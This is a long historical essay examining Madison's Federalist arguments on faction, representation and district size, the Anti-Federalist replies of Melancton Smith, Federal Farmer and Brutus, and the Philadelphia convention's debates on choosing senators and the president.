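In an April memorandum, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, Madison had identified two causes of unjust state laws, one of which was the representatives. He wrote that men seek office out of ambition, personal interest or concern for the public good, and that experience showed the first two to be the most common. He argued that self-interested candidates also work hardest and win most often, and that the next election may not remove them because the same tactics can work again. Even an honest representative may become "the dupe of a favorite leader" who hides selfish aims behind popular eloquence.

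Madison thought the other cause, the people themselves, was "still more fatal". A majority that shares an interest will usually pursue it at the expense of everyone else. He considered three possible restraints and rejected each. The first was self-interest, but people forget that honesty serves them in the long run. The second, concern for reputation, does little because each member of a crowd bears only a small share of the blame. No Rhode Islander weighing paper money, he wrote, had ever cared what people in France or Holland would think of it. The third, religion, also fails, since members of assemblies join under oath in acts that their consciences would reject in private.

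The difference from Gerry affects which remedy would work. Giving the decision to better-informed people may help if demagogues deceive the voters. But if the voters know what they want and it is unjust, a well-informed representative who follows their wishes will carry out the same injustice more efficiently.

### *The Federalist 10*, step by step

Madison published the argument in November 1787 in *The Federalist 10*, under the name "Publius", which he shared with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay. The essay is about faction, which he defines as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to other citizens' rights or to the lasting good of the community.

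1. **Nobody can remove the causes of faction.** A government could abolish liberty, but that would be worse than the disease. It could not give everyone the same opinions and interests, because human reason is fallible and people differ in their ability to acquire property.
2. **Legislators are judges in their own cause.** A law on private debts sets creditors against debtors, and both sit in the legislature that decides. Wise statesmen might balance the two, but they "will not always be at the helm".
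3. **The danger comes mainly from majorities.** A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb society, but the majority can outvote it. A majority faction can carry out its plans lawfully.
4. **Conscience will not stop a majority.** Moral and religious motives weaken as the number of people acting together grows, and so fail when the public most needs them.
5. **A constitution must therefore work on the majority itself.** It has to prevent most people from sharing the same unjust aim at the same time, or else make it hard for them to act on it together.
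6. **A pure democracy can do neither.** Its citizens meet in one place, where a majority will nearly always share some passion and can easily agree on a plan.

Madison writes that a republic differs from a pure democracy in two ways. It entrusts government to a small number of elected citizens, and it can cover more people and territory. He derives three separate protections from these differences, though readers often treat the three as one.

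| Protection | Intended effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Better judges | Representatives see the public good more clearly than the public does | Representatives who are wiser and fairer than their voters |
| Better candidates | Large districts offer more fit people for each seat and make electoral trickery harder | Voters who can recognise fitness |
| More interests | An unjust majority is less likely to form or to act together | Interests that remain divided |

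The arguments about better judges and better candidates both depend on filtering who gets into office. The variety of interests could protect a minority without this filtering, even if every representative were just as selfish as the people who elected him.

### Better judges, or worse ones

Madison writes that representation can "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a chosen body of citizens. Their wisdom may help them see the country's true interest, and their patriotism and love of justice make them less likely to sacrifice it to a passing advantage. He says only that it "may well happen" that representatives will serve the public good better than the people would by meeting to decide for themselves.

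Madison then concedes that "the effect may be inverted". Men with factious tempers, local prejudices or sinister designs may win votes by intrigue or corruption "and then betray the interests of the people". Representation gives more power to whoever is elected, so it makes decisions worse when the representatives are worse than the public. It also makes some mistakes harder to correct. The Athenians reconsidered their decision on Mytilene at a second assembly, but voters betrayed by a representative must wait for the next election, which on Madison's account the representative could also win by intrigue or corruption.

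Representation alone therefore cannot answer the complaint about demagogues. Madison has to show that large republics will usually elect the right people.

### Better candidates

His first reason is that a large republic has a larger number of fit candidates for each seat. Any legislature must be large enough to prevent a few members from conspiring and small enough to avoid confusion, so a large republic has fewer representatives in proportion to its population. Rhode Island had at least one for every thousand people, whereas the Constitution allowed at most one for every thirty thousand. If the same proportion of people are fit to serve in both places, a seat in Congress has at least thirty times as many fit candidates as a seat in Rhode Island's legislature.

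A republic with thirty times the population has thirty times as many fit candidates, but also thirty times as many unfit ones, including talented demagogues. The larger pool helps voters who can recognise competence, but voters who choose whoever speaks best will only get a better speaker.

Madison also argues that unworthy candidates will find it harder to practise "the vicious arts by which elections are too often carried" on a large electorate, and that voters will then turn to men of real merit and widely established reputation. Wilson made the same claim in the convention on 6 June, in a speech included in Keyser's *Debating the Virginia Plan (June 6-7)* (2020). He said that bad elections came from small districts, where bad men could "intrigue themselves into office".

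Madison's argument that large districts hinder unworthy candidates is plausible for bribery, since buying drinks for thirty thousand people costs more than buying them for a thousand. The argument is much weaker for deception. Spreading a false story by newspaper costs little more in a large district than in a small one, and a smaller share of readers in the large district will know the candidate well enough to doubt it. Anti-Federalists, the Constitution's opponents, also objected that large districts would favour the prominent over the wise.

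Madison had given evidence against large districts on 31 May, when Wilson proposed combining several districts to elect senators. Virginia already did this, Madison said, and voters in the large counties preferred their own residents to better men from the small ones, partly because a less able man was better known at home than an abler one from elsewhere. *The Federalist 10* nevertheless treats an established reputation as a sign of merit.

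### More interests

Madison's main argument relies on the size of the society and does not require voters to choose well. A small society contains few distinct interests, so one of them will often have a majority, and its members live close enough together to organise. "Extend the sphere", he writes, and there will be more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. Even if it has such a motive, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together.

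Paper money illustrates the argument. Rhode Island's debtors could control their own legislature, but the Constitution gave the state only one of the 65 seats in the first House of Representatives. To pass a paper-money law for the whole country, they would have needed allies among merchants, planters and manufacturers in other states, many of whom were creditors. Madison writes that factious leaders may "kindle a flame" in their own states but be unable to spread it through the others.

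Madison says that a republic's greater size "principally" makes faction less dangerous. Two earlier statements of the theory have the same emphasis. In *Vices*, he presents the larger republic first and calls an election process that would bring out "the purest and noblest characters" an "auxiliary desideratum", or a further thing to be desired. In the convention on 6 June, he said that popular election could help to secure better representatives, but he called enlarging the sphere "the only remedy" for majority oppression.

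Even if representation completely failed to filter out demagogues, Madison would still have an argument for a large republic. Suppose every district elected a demagogue who promised to rob some other group. In a large republic, they would want to rob different groups, so most of their schemes would fail for lack of a majority. The protection is incomplete, because they might still trade votes to pass each other's schemes.

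A large republic seems to obstruct good majorities as much as bad ones. Madison replies that people with dishonest aims distrust one another, and find it harder to communicate as their numbers grow, while people with honest aims can speak openly. This assumes that unjust majorities know they are unjust. But Gerry told the convention on 7 June that county conventions in Massachusetts had openly declared for a paper currency that would lose its value, so the debtors there evidently didn't think they had anything to hide.

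Madison's theory is harder to apply to a leader who appeals to something most citizens share, such as fear of a foreign enemy. It explains why debtors in one state might not find enough allies in another, but a war could frighten all thirteen states at once. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison took up Hume's hopeful point about distance but left out Hume's warning that a large country may unite behind one revered leader.

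The variety of interests in a larger republic also does not protect people who have no vote. In his speech of 6 June, Madison described slavery as "the most oppressive dominion ever exercised by man over man" and used it to show what happens when a majority has the power to oppress. But enslaved people gained no protection from this variety, because they could not join a coalition or refuse to join one.

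The states remained small. Madison wanted Congress to have a veto over their laws, but the convention refused. It instead forbade the states to issue paper money or to pass laws that impaired contracts. These bans limited what a state majority could decide, but they did not improve anyone's judgment. The end of state paper money after 1789 is therefore not good evidence that the extended republic worked as Madison had predicted.

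### How large an assembly should be

A representative assembly can also become a crowd if it is too large. In *The Federalist 55*, of February 1788, Publius, probably Madison, argued that an assembly needs some minimum number of members to allow free discussion and prevent conspiracy. He thought a body of about sixty-five was safer with power than one of half a dozen, but that making it ten times larger would not make it ten times safer, and that at several thousand members greater size would make it less safe. Even if every Athenian had been a Socrates, he wrote, the assembly "would still have been a mob". Hume had quoted a similar remark by Cardinal de Retz, a French politician, that all numerous assemblies are "mere mob" whoever belongs to them.

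Choosing better people is not enough if a large body will behave badly whatever its members are like. Madison developed this point a week later in *The Federalist 58*. He argued that the larger an assembly grows, the fewer men actually direct it. A larger share of its members will have little information and weak abilities, and eloquence works best on such people. In the ancient republics, he noted, a single orator often ruled as if he held a sceptre. Adding representatives could therefore make a government look more democratic while giving a few skilled speakers more control over it.

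Madison never gives a precise upper limit on the number of representatives. He defends the 65 members of the first House as enough for now, and expects about a hundred after the first census, two hundred in twenty-five years and four hundred in fifty. The last figure would slightly exceed the lower house of Massachusetts, which then had between three and four hundred members. According to Gerry, the worst men in the state got into its legislature, and several had recently been convicted of infamous crimes. His complaint does not prove that size was to blame, but four hundred seems high given how much Madison worried about orators.

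Keeping the assembly small also makes each district larger. In *The Federalist 10* Madison acknowledges that a representative with too many voters will know too little about local circumstances, while one with too few will be too attached to local interests to pursue national aims. He thought the federal system eased this problem by leaving local matters to the state legislatures.

### Ambition against ambition

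In *The Federalist 51*, Madison turns to what should happen when bad or merely ambitious men hold office. He writes that dependence on the people is the primary control on a government, but that experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". To make up for "the defect of better motives", he proposes dividing power among separate departments and giving the members of each the means and the motive to resist the others. A senator who cares only about his own importance will still defend the Senate, because his importance depends on it.

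Madison wanted each department to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and ideally the people would choose them all through separate channels. He made an exception for judges for two reasons. Judges need special qualifications, so the method of choosing them should above all be the one that best secures those qualifications. They also hold office permanently, so they will soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Madison thus treats competence as the main purpose of selection for judges, but not for legislators.

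Rival ambitions restrain a demagogue only if other officials gain more by opposing him than by following him. A legislator who owes his seat to a popular president may decide that loyalty will help his career more. Madison's argument is stronger against a gradual concentration of power that threatens other officials' positions than against a leader who can offer his supporters advancement.

At the end of the essay, Madison returns to the variety of interests, writing that in a republic as large and varied as the United States, a majority could seldom unite on any principles except "justice and the general good". He does not mention the superior wisdom of representatives in that passage.

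### Hume or conscience?

According to Douglass Adair's *The Tenth Federalist Revisited*, few commentators gave *The Federalist 10* special importance until 1913, when the historian Charles Beard used it in an economic interpretation of the Constitution. In another essay, *That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science* (1957), Adair argued that Madison had taken much of the argument from Hume. An article in the online magazine The Federalist, *A Close Reading of Federalist No. 10* (2019), quotes some of his evidence. Madison calls liberty an "aliment", or food, of faction. Hume had used this unusual word in writing about faction, and Adair says Madison never used it again. Adair also found that Madison had copied one sentence almost whole and followed a similar order of ideas, and he imagined Madison writing with Hume's *Essays* open on the table.

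Other scholars have pointed to Madison's experience of Virginian politics instead. Mark Spencer (2005), in *Hume and Madison on Faction*, argues that both influences mattered, since Madison absorbed Hume's books while living through the factional disputes of the 1780s. Spencer thinks Hume mattered even more than Adair believed, especially through his *History of England*. The philosopher Samuel Fleischacker finds a closer model in Adam Smith, who argued that where there are many religious sects, none can easily dominate. Madison makes the same point in *The Federalist 51*, so he may well have drawn on both Hume and Smith.

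In *Beyond Hume*, Zubia (2026) accepts that Madison learned from Hume about faction and institutions, but calls the image of the open book unfounded and the usual picture of a Humean Madison misleading. He stresses Madison's education at Princeton under John Witherspoon, a Scottish minister who taught that conscience, enlightened by reason, can govern passion and interest. On Zubia's reading, Madison wanted representatives above all to reason about the common good, and the clash of interests was a secondary protection. He cites *The Federalist 57*, which says that a constitution should first obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He also cites a later newspaper essay in which Madison ridiculed the idea of creating more parties so that they could check one another, comparing it to promoting new vices to counteract the old ones.

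If Adair is right, Madison's system can work even with untrustworthy representatives, because rival interests will limit the damage they do. Bad representatives are a more serious failure if Zubia is right, since checks can prevent some abuses but representatives must still identify the common good themselves. Even so, the source of Madison's ideas does not establish how far he trusted representatives. Hume's own plan relied heavily on successive elections and on educated men, so a faithful follower of Hume might have trusted these filters more than Madison did.

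Zubia is persuasive that Madison wanted wise representatives and did not see politics as merely a balance of selfish interests. He is less persuasive about which protection Madison put first. Madison could want good representatives and still design a government that could survive bad ones, and in *Vices* and *The Federalist 10* he gives more weight to the size and variety of the republic.

Madison made his most direct statement on trust in a June 1788 speech, printed as *James Madison in the Virginia Convention*, to the convention debating whether Virginia should ratify the Constitution. He said he relied on the people to have enough virtue and intelligence to choose good men, and did not expect "the most exalted integrity and sublime virtue" from members of Congress. Without some virtue in the people, he said, no form of government could make them secure. On this account, the quality of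 the representatives depends on the judgment of the voters, which Sherman and Gerry had doubted.

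## The objection that large districts choose the prominent, not the wise

Madison expected voters in a large district to turn to men with widely established reputations. His opponents in New York agreed but thought this a serious fault. They argued that only the rich, the famous and the well organised can make themselves known to tens of thousands of people, so a large district elects prominent men, whether or not they are wise.

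Melancton Smith gave the fullest version of this objection on 21 June 1788, at New York's ratifying convention. He was a merchant who, according to the introduction to *Melancton Smith's Speech in the New York Convention*, had been a sheriff, a judge and a member of Congress. Two pseudonymous writers, "Brutus" and "Federal Farmer", had already published much of the argument, Brutus a week before *The Federalist 10* appeared. Their identities are uncertain, but a modern edition of the writings of Smith and his circle includes both, so the three may not have arrived at the argument independently.

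### Whom forty thousand people can know

*Federal Farmer 9* (January 1788) sorts candidates into three classes: natural aristocrats; popular demagogues, who often have some ability but no principles and "rise into notice by their noise and arts"; and the solid, well-informed men of each town, who judge well but say little in public meetings. A man of the third class may be known to a few thousand people but not to thirty or forty thousand, so he has almost no chance in a large district.

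New York's own numbers show the difference in scale. They come from the debate of 21 June, which Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates* reproduces.

| Body | Members | Population | People per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Assembly | 65 | 240,000 | about 3,700 |
| New York's seats in the first House | 6 | 240,000 | 40,000 |
| The whole first House | 65 | 3,000,000 | about 46,000 |
| The House at the constitutional maximum | 100 | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |

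Suppose a thousand people know a farmer well enough to judge him. They would make up more than a quarter of the people represented by an average Assembly seat, but only one in forty of the people in a congressional district. A general known to half the state would not be at the same disadvantage in the larger district. The comparison is a little unfair, because New York elected its assemblymen by county, several at a time, and the largest counties had nearly as many voters as a congressional district would. But in most of the state the farmer would have had a much better chance of reaching the Assembly than Congress.

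Organisation adds to the advantage of the prominent. Smith, in *Melancton Smith Speech*, observed that "the great easily form associations", while ordinary people find it hard to combine and the great encourage them to divide. A plurality can then defeat a divided majority, as in an Athenian ostracism. If 1,000 of 5,000 voters support a rich landowner and the other 4,000 split evenly among five farmers, the landowner wins with 1,000 votes to each farmer's 800. Smith thought ordinary voters would rarely unite behind anyone except a great man or "some popular demagogue, who will probably be destitute of principle".

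Madison had counted on large districts to hinder demagogues. If Smith was right that large districts favor well-known candidates, they also remove the demagogue's most trustworthy rivals, since being well known is the one advantage a demagogue is sure to have. But neither Smith nor the Federal Farmer named a demagogue who had won this way.

### Natural aristocracy and the middling class

Harrington had used "natural aristocracy" for the wisest members of a community, but Smith used it for everyone who commands unusual respect in a country without hereditary titles. He said that birth, education, talents and wealth create distinctions as visible and influential as "titles, stars and garters". *Federal Farmer, no. 7* put the number of natural aristocrats at four or five thousand men. It included governors, members of Congress, senior judges and officers, leading professional men and owners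 of large property, and described the line as partly arbitrary.

Alexander Hamilton, also a delegate in New York, replied that by this definition every distinguished man is an aristocrat. Smith accepted the definition and said the dispute was about things, not words. His definition included talent, so he did not deny that some of these men deserved their reputations. But a voter forty miles away sees only the respect a man commands and cannot easily tell whether he earned or inherited it.

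Smith thought that men of middling means, above all the "substantial yeomanry" who farmed their own land, were better guardians of liberty. They had to work for a living and had less money to spend on their ambitions. They felt the weight of taxes, which the rich paid easily. They also shared interests with both the poor and the rich, since burdens on the poor and laws that made property insecure would hurt them too. He concluded that they promoted the public interest when they pursued their own. Smith still wanted some of the rich in Congress, because "they would be more dangerous out of power than in it", but he wanted enough middling members there to control them.

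Smith's claim about shared interests is the weakest part of his case. Rhode Island's farmers owned property, but many of them supported paper money at their creditors' expense. The Federal Farmer writes that merchants governing alone would tax land, and that farmers governing alone would tax trade. This supports giving every class some representatives rather than trusting one class to act for all. Smith's career also fits his theory poorly, because as a former member of Congress he belonged to the class that supposedly could not feel what farmers felt.

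### Two separate charges

One objection to large districts is that they are unjust. *Brutus III* argues that representatives should resemble the people so closely that a stranger could judge the country's character from theirs. Brutus thought New York's six members could not resemble its farmers, merchants and mechanics, and he expected all six to be rich. He calculated that if only a bare quorum attended, seventeen representatives and eight senators could pass any law. The objection would hold even if all twenty-five were brilliant, because they would still be making laws for people whose needs they did not share.

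The other charge is that large districts fail to elect competent representatives. Smith said a legislature needs the knowledge of politics and commerce that educated men have the leisure to acquire. It also needs to know how people make a living and which taxes they can bear, and he thought middling men generally knew more about this. A House of gifted lawyers would have too little of this knowledge, and the Federal Farmer expected that lawyers would often be a majority in so small a body.

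A House of skilful landlords might govern efficiently but in the interest of landlords, and a House that matched the population trade by trade might be fair but bad at its work. The Federal Farmer conceded that the natural aristocracy had "abilities, ambition, and general knowledge", but credited everyone else with more honesty. On that view, voters in large districts do choose representatives with one part of competence, which is ability. Whether ability matters more than honesty depends on the office. Aristotle would choose a treasurer for honesty before skill, and these writers worried most about the power to tax.

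### More seats, smaller districts, rotation and recall

*Federal Farmer, no. 11* called for more representatives, better rules for electing them, a right to recall them, and rotation in office.

He wanted at least twice as many representatives and estimated the extra cost at 21,600 dollars a year, about the cost of one company of soldiers. He also pointed out that the Philadelphia convention had changed its limit from one member per 40,000 people to one per 30,000 at the last moment and without debate, so the figure was not based on any principle. Smith moved for one member per 20,000 people until the House reached three hundred members.

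These increases were too small by the writers' own reasoning. At one member per 20,000 people, the farmer with a thousand acquaintances would still know only one person in twenty in his district. The House would have needed more than 800 members in 1788 to have districts as small as the average Assembly seat, and Smith himself thought a thousand were too many to deliberate.

His proposals on voting rules were more promising. The Constitution allowed a state to elect all its representatives statewide. In the debate of 26 June, which the online archive ConSource reproduces, Smith asked for a separate district for each member and for election by a majority. James Duane, another delegate, objected that a majority would rarely agree on one man, so the state would have to hold a second election. Smith answered that Massachusetts and Connecticut managed this without leaving anyone unrepresented.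 A second election between the two leading candidates would have given the 4,000 voters in the example a chance to unite behind one farmer, and it would not have required a larger House.

Rotation would have made members leave office for a time. The Federal Farmer suggested two years out of Congress after four years in it, so that legislators would live among their constituents and see how their laws worked. He exempted judges and heads of departments, whose work takes years to learn. A resolution quoted in Colonial Brewer's *Antifederalist No. 65* (2021) proposed limiting senators to six years in any twelve and letting state legislatures recall them at any time.

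Rotation and recall would keep members closer to the public after an election, but neither would help a farmer win one. Rotation might replace an experienced prominent man with an inexperienced one. Recall could also help a demagogue turn the voters against an honest member. The Federal Farmer admitted that party stories may mislead the people for a while, but he expected a recall to involve a fair hearing and thought that anyone who moved for one would stake his reputation on it.

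New York ratified in July 1788 without making any of these changes a condition, and Smith, who had changed his mind, voted in favour.

### Would voters choose merchants anyway?

Hamilton, in *Federalist, no. 35* (January 1788), called the representation of every class by its own members "altogether visionary". He argued that it would not happen unless the Constitution reserved seats for each occupation. Mechanics would vote for merchants because they regarded them as their natural patrons and knew that they themselves lacked the acquired skills that count in a debating assembly. Large and small landowners shared an interest in low taxes on land. Lawyers and other professional men had no separate interest and could act as impartial arbiters. In *Federalist, no. 36*, he added that merchants, landowners and professional men would fill almost every seat whether the House was large or small.

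Hamilton thus largely agreed with Smith about who would win, and disputed only whether it mattered and whether district size was the cause. His best evidence on size was New York's state senate, whose 24 members came from four districts averaging 60,000 people, larger than the congressional districts would be. Owners of moderate estates prevailed there, he wrote, as they did in the Assembly. If so, Smith exaggerated the effect of size. But Hamilton did not define "moderate", and each district elected several senators at once.

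His claim that landowners have a common interest is much less convincing. Suppose a government must raise 100 dollars from two men, one with 900 acres and the other with 100. A land tax charged by the acre takes 90 dollars from the first and 10 from the second, while a poll tax takes 50 from each. Both men want a low tax on land, but if a poll tax replaces it, the small owner pays five times as much. The Federal Farmer had this sort of choice in mind when he warned that Congress could divide a state's share of a tax among heads, land, houses and labour as it pleased.

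At the convention Hamilton also argued that small districts can be worse. Elliot's Debates records him saying that wealth has a "more complete influence" in a small district, because a great man's neighbours depend on him. He blamed the corruption of the British House of Commons on its boroughs, many of which the king controlled, and said that people generally thought the members for the larger counties incorruptible. This is a good answer to anyone who expects small districts to free voters from the rich. But a county member needed land worth £600 a year to sit, so the British case suggests that large districts can produce honest members who are not from the middling class.

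Hamilton then conceded that voters would raise merit "even from obscurity" only while property remained fairly equally divided. As riches accumulated in fewer hands, voters would come to treat virtue as "only a graceful appendage of wealth". He thought no constitution could prevent this.

### Madison's five ties

Madison, in *The Federalist 57* (February 1788), answered the charge that representatives would sacrifice the many to the few by listing five things that would bind representatives to their constituents.

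| What binds the representative | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The voters preferred him, presumably for his good qualities | Smith doubted that distant voters could see those qualities |
| He feels grateful for the honour | He may feel most grateful to the friends who organised his election |
| Pride and ambition attach him to a system that promotes him | They give him a reason to protect elections, not to learn what farmers need |
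| He must soon face the voters again | His rivals may be as rich and as remote as he is |
| His own laws bind him and his friends | An equal tax weighs less on the rich, and public office may more than repay him |

Madison admitted that the first three ties would be "very insufficient" without frequent elections, and the need for re-election is the strongest of the five. A member who ruins his district's farmers gives any rival, even a rich one, a reason to take up their cause. The last tie is weaker. The Federal Farmer had pointed out in January that a man who gains more from an oppressive measure than he loses by it has an interest in passing it. He added that since 1774 Congress had given a large proportion of the offices it controlled to its present or former members.

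All the ties except the first concern a representative's loyalty in office. They could make an incompetent man try hard to please his district without making him good at his job.

Madison also appealed to experience. Each representative would have five or six thousand voters, about ten times as many as a typical state legislator, but some American officials already had electorates that large or larger. Philadelphia, with more than 50,000 inhabitants, chose a single member of Pennsylvania's executive council. Connecticut elected the twelve members of its upper house statewide, and several states elected their governors that way. Madison asked whether any of these men had betrayed the public.

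The Federal Farmer had cited the governors as evidence for his own side, because voters always gave the office to "some very conspicuous or very popular character". Both men could be right. Statewide elections had produced prominent governors who did not overthrow anyone's liberty. That record eases the fear of treason, but it is weak evidence of whether voters had overlooked wiser men.

### Manin on elections of any size

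The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997) that both Federalists and Anti-Federalists believed elections select people who are in some way superior to their electors. He thought elections by their nature have this aristocratic effect, even when everyone may vote and stand for office. In the chapter *A democratic aristocracy*, though, he describes how the spread of the vote and the end of wealth requirements for representatives encouraged a belief that representation was moving towards popular government.

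Manin gives four reasons why elections favour prominent candidates. Voters may prefer a candidate for any quality they like, including his family or his looks. A candidate needs something his rivals lack to be chosen. People notice whoever stands out. Spreading information about a candidate costs money, which favours the rich.

A larger district strengthens the last two effects, because it has more people to reach and fewer who already know the candidate, but it does not much change the first two. A smaller district would therefore reduce the advantage of prominence without ending it, and the farmer who won an Assembly seat would probably be the best-known farmer in his county. The Federal Farmer accepted this, and wrote that even in a small state the best practical representation must be "several degrees more aristocratical than the body of the people".

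Superiority here means only what voters admire. Equality by Lot (2016), a blog about choosing officials by lottery, translates a 2007 interview in which Manin says that voters decide which distinguishing qualities count. Voters will then elect competent people only if they value competence. Equality by Lot objects that in the 2016 American presidential election most supporters of each candidate said they were mainly voting against the other, so voters may not have admired the winner's distinctive qualities. This is a fair correction to Manin's wording, but it does not affect his points about visibility and money, which help even an unpopular candidate reach the ballot.

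Neither side in 1788 considered choosing representatives by lot. A lottery would have given farmers and mechanics seats roughly in proportion to their numbers, as Brutus wanted, but it would not have selected for competence.

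## How senators and the president were to be chosen

The Philadelphia convention let voters elect the House of Representatives directly but had smaller bodies choose senators and the president. The delegates took a week to decide that state legislatures would elect senators. They argued for three months about how to choose the president and reversed themselves several times.

### Giving the Senate to the states

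Under the Virginia Plan, the delegates' working outline, the lower house would have elected the upper one from candidates nominated by the state legislatures. On 31 May the convention rejected this by seven votes to three, with each state casting one vote. Wilson objected that the Senate ought to be independent of both the lower house and the state legislatures, according to Madison's notes, reproduced by Teaching American History. The vote left "a chasm" in the plan, which had no method of choosing senators for a week.

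On 7 June, John Dickinson of Delaware moved that the state legislatures should elect senators. He wanted the Senate to resemble the British House of Lords as closely as possible, according to Teaching American History's *Thursday, June 7*, and thought legislatures were the most likely to pick men of rank and property. Gerry favored the method for a different reason. He said that most voters lived off the land and wrongly supposed that merchants and creditors were their enemies, whereas legislatures had "more sense of character" and had sometimes refused paper money that the people wanted.

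Madison answered that state legislatures had issued paper money whenever the people asked for it, and sometimes without being asked. He thought it contradictory to fear that Congress would imitate the state legislatures while calling those legislatures the only proper check on it. His objection applies to any body that chooses officials for the voters but answers to those same voters, since its members will probably share the voters' aims. The states differed, though. The Massachusetts legislature had resisted paper money, while Rhode Island's had issued it.

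Wilson's alternative, popular election in large districts, lost by ten states to one. Just before the vote on Dickinson's motion to have the state legislatures choose senators, Mason argued that the states needed some means of defending themselves against the national government, and that the best means was a share in choosing it. The motion passed with the support of all ten states that voted. The legislatures therefore had two jobs, to find able men and to protect their own states, and the best man for one might not be the best for the other.

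### Age, long terms and the hemlock

Publius, probably Madison, defended the Senate in *Federalist 62* and *Federalist 63*, which the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) republished in 2023. A senator had to be thirty and a citizen for nine years, compared with twenty-five and seven for a representative, because the office required "greater extent of information and stability of character". John Jay gave a better reason in *Federalist 64*, one that does not assume age makes anyone competent. He argued that by thirty a man has been in view long enough for others to judge him, so they are less likely to be deceived by a brilliant appearance that passes like a meteor.

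Publius wrote very little about who should choose senators. In the passage printed in Oxford University Press' *Federalist 62*, he says that choice by the state legislatures favours "a select appointment" and gives the states a part in the federal government, and that he need not dwell on it. Constituting America's *Federalist No. 62* estimates that the Senate's size, terms and powers take up more than 90 percent of his discussion.

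Publius rested his case for the Senate mainly on its small size and six-year term. Large assemblies, he wrote, give way to sudden passions and let factious leaders seduce them, so the body that checks them should be smaller and its members should serve longer terms. Madison had told the convention that the Senate should act with more coolness, system and wisdom than the House, and that adding members would bring in the faults it was supposed to correct. Publius added that men who leave private business to serve briefly in a legislature don't have time to learn the work. A long term can therefore make a senator more competent in office, even if his state legislature chose him for poor reasons.

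In *Federalist 63*, Publius argued that a body like the Senate could hold back a misguided people until reason regained its authority, and that it would have spared the Athenians the shame of voting a man "the hemlock on one day, and statues on the next". The University of Louisville's *On the Senate* takes this as a reference to the execution of Socrates in 399 BC.

Socrates is a poor example because a jury convicted him after a trial, and a senate that reviewed legislation would have had no say in the verdict. The story of the statue comes from Diogenes Laertius, who wrote some six centuries later and named a sculptor who worked mostly in the decades after the trial. The generals condemned after Arginusae would have been a better example for Publius, since the assembly did decide their case and, according to Xenophon, soon regretted it. But Athens already had a smaller body, the Council,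 which itself put the proposal to judge the generals together before the assembly. Athens chose the Council's members by lot for one-year terms, so Publius could fairly reply that such a body needs members with enough standing and time in office to resist a crowd.

He also considered the objection that people spread over a large country would not catch violent passions as people in a crowded city do. He agreed that this mattered a great deal but thought other precautions were still needed. Distance could even make things worse, he wrote, because people might believe a false story for longer once self-interested men had spread it. *The Federalist 10* had not mentioned this danger.

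### Who should choose the president?

The convention's votes on the presidency went back and forth between Congress and electors.

| Date in 1787 | Proposal | States for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Electors whom voters choose in districts | 2–8 |
| 2 June | Choice by Congress for a seven-year term | 8–2 |
| 17 July | Election by the people | 1–9 |
| 17 July | Electors whom the state legislatures appoint | 2–8 |
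| 17 July | Choice by Congress | Unanimous |
| 19 July | Choice by electors | 6–3, with one divided |
| 24 July | Choice by Congress | 7–4 |
| 6 September | Choice by electors | 9–2 |

Wilson suggested popular election of the president on 1 June, though he feared that it would seem "chimerical". Madison (1908) records in *The Journal of the Debates in the Convention which Framed the Constitution* that Mason liked the idea but thought it impracticable. Sherman wanted Congress to choose the president and keep him "absolutely dependent", because he thought the president's job was to carry out Congress's will. The next day Wilson proposed electors instead, and the National Park Service's *June 2, 1787* notes that only Pennsylvania and Maryland supported him. Gerry doubted that people in large districts knew enough about individual men to choose even the electors.

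Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania revived the proposal for popular election of the president on 17 July. According to Madison's *Tuesday, July 17*, Morris said the people would always prefer a man of "continental reputation", while Congress would choose by intrigue, like cardinals electing a pope. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina replied that "a few active and designing men" would lead the people. Mason said asking the people to choose a president was like asking a blind man to judge colors.

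Mason's reason for the comparison, contemptuous as it sounds, was that the country was too large for voters to know enough about the candidates. Newspapers and better roads might in time give voters that knowledge, but they would do less to stop Pinckney's designing men, who could use the same newspapers.

Morris thought such men could mislead a small district but never a continent. Madison's *Thursday, July 19* records him saying two days later that a large electorate would be safe from the "momentary lies" that often decide local elections. He worried instead about a demagogue in Congress, warning that if Congress could impeach the president, the president would become the tool of a faction or of "some leading demagogue in the Legislature".

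Choice by Congress also made re-election a problem, because a president who wanted a second term would try to please Congress and so would not check it. A one-term limit would take away a strong motive to behave well, and Morris said it would encourage a president to "make hay while the sun shines". The country would also lose his experience.

The delegates turned to electors on 19 July to avoid this difficulty, but gave them up five days later. William Houstoun of Georgia doubted that capable men would travel from distant states to serve. Madison's *Tuesday, July 24* records Hugh Williamson of North Carolina's prediction that the electors would not even be men of the second rank, because better men would prefer a seat in Congress. Gerry disagreed, saying that state governors would not think the task beneath them.

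Wilson then proposed something close to the Venetian method. A lottery would pick no more than fifteen members of Congress, who would withdraw at once and stay together until they had elected a president. Gerry objected that the lottery might pick unworthy men, who would choose an unworthy president. Morris thought it better to leave the decision to chance than to intrigue.

On 25 July Madison considered who should choose the president. In Teaching American History's *Wednesday, July 25*, he warned that European powers would spend freely to influence a choice by Congress, as they had in Poland's royal elections. He thought state legislatures would pick a president who would not oppose their favourite schemes, and that if state governors chose, candidates could court them in advance. That left electors or the people, and he liked popular election best "with all its imperfections". Oliver Ellsworth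 of Connecticut replied that voters in the largest states would always elect one of their own.

### The September rules

At the end of August the convention referred its unfinished business to a committee with one member from each of the eleven states then present. On 4 September the committee reported a plan for electors, set out in Teaching American History's *Tuesday, September 4*. Each state would have as many electors as it had senators and representatives together, and its legislature would decide how to appoint them. The delegates spent two days amending the plan before approving it.

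| Rule | Danger it addressed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Electors serve for one election only | Candidates or foreign governments could win over a permanent body in advance | Electors might be minor figures with little reputation to lose |
| Members of Congress and federal officeholders may not serve | A president could get himself re-elected by men who depended on him | He could still promise them offices afterwards |
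| Electors meet in their own states and all vote on the same day | Electors could conspire, or excite one another and the public | They could not share what they knew with electors elsewhere |
| Each elector votes for two people, at least one from another state | Each state would support only its own man | An elector could waste his second vote on somebody obscure |
| If nobody has a majority, the House chooses among the top five, with one vote per state | A man with little support could win outright, or the Senate could make the president its creature | A small part of the House could decide |

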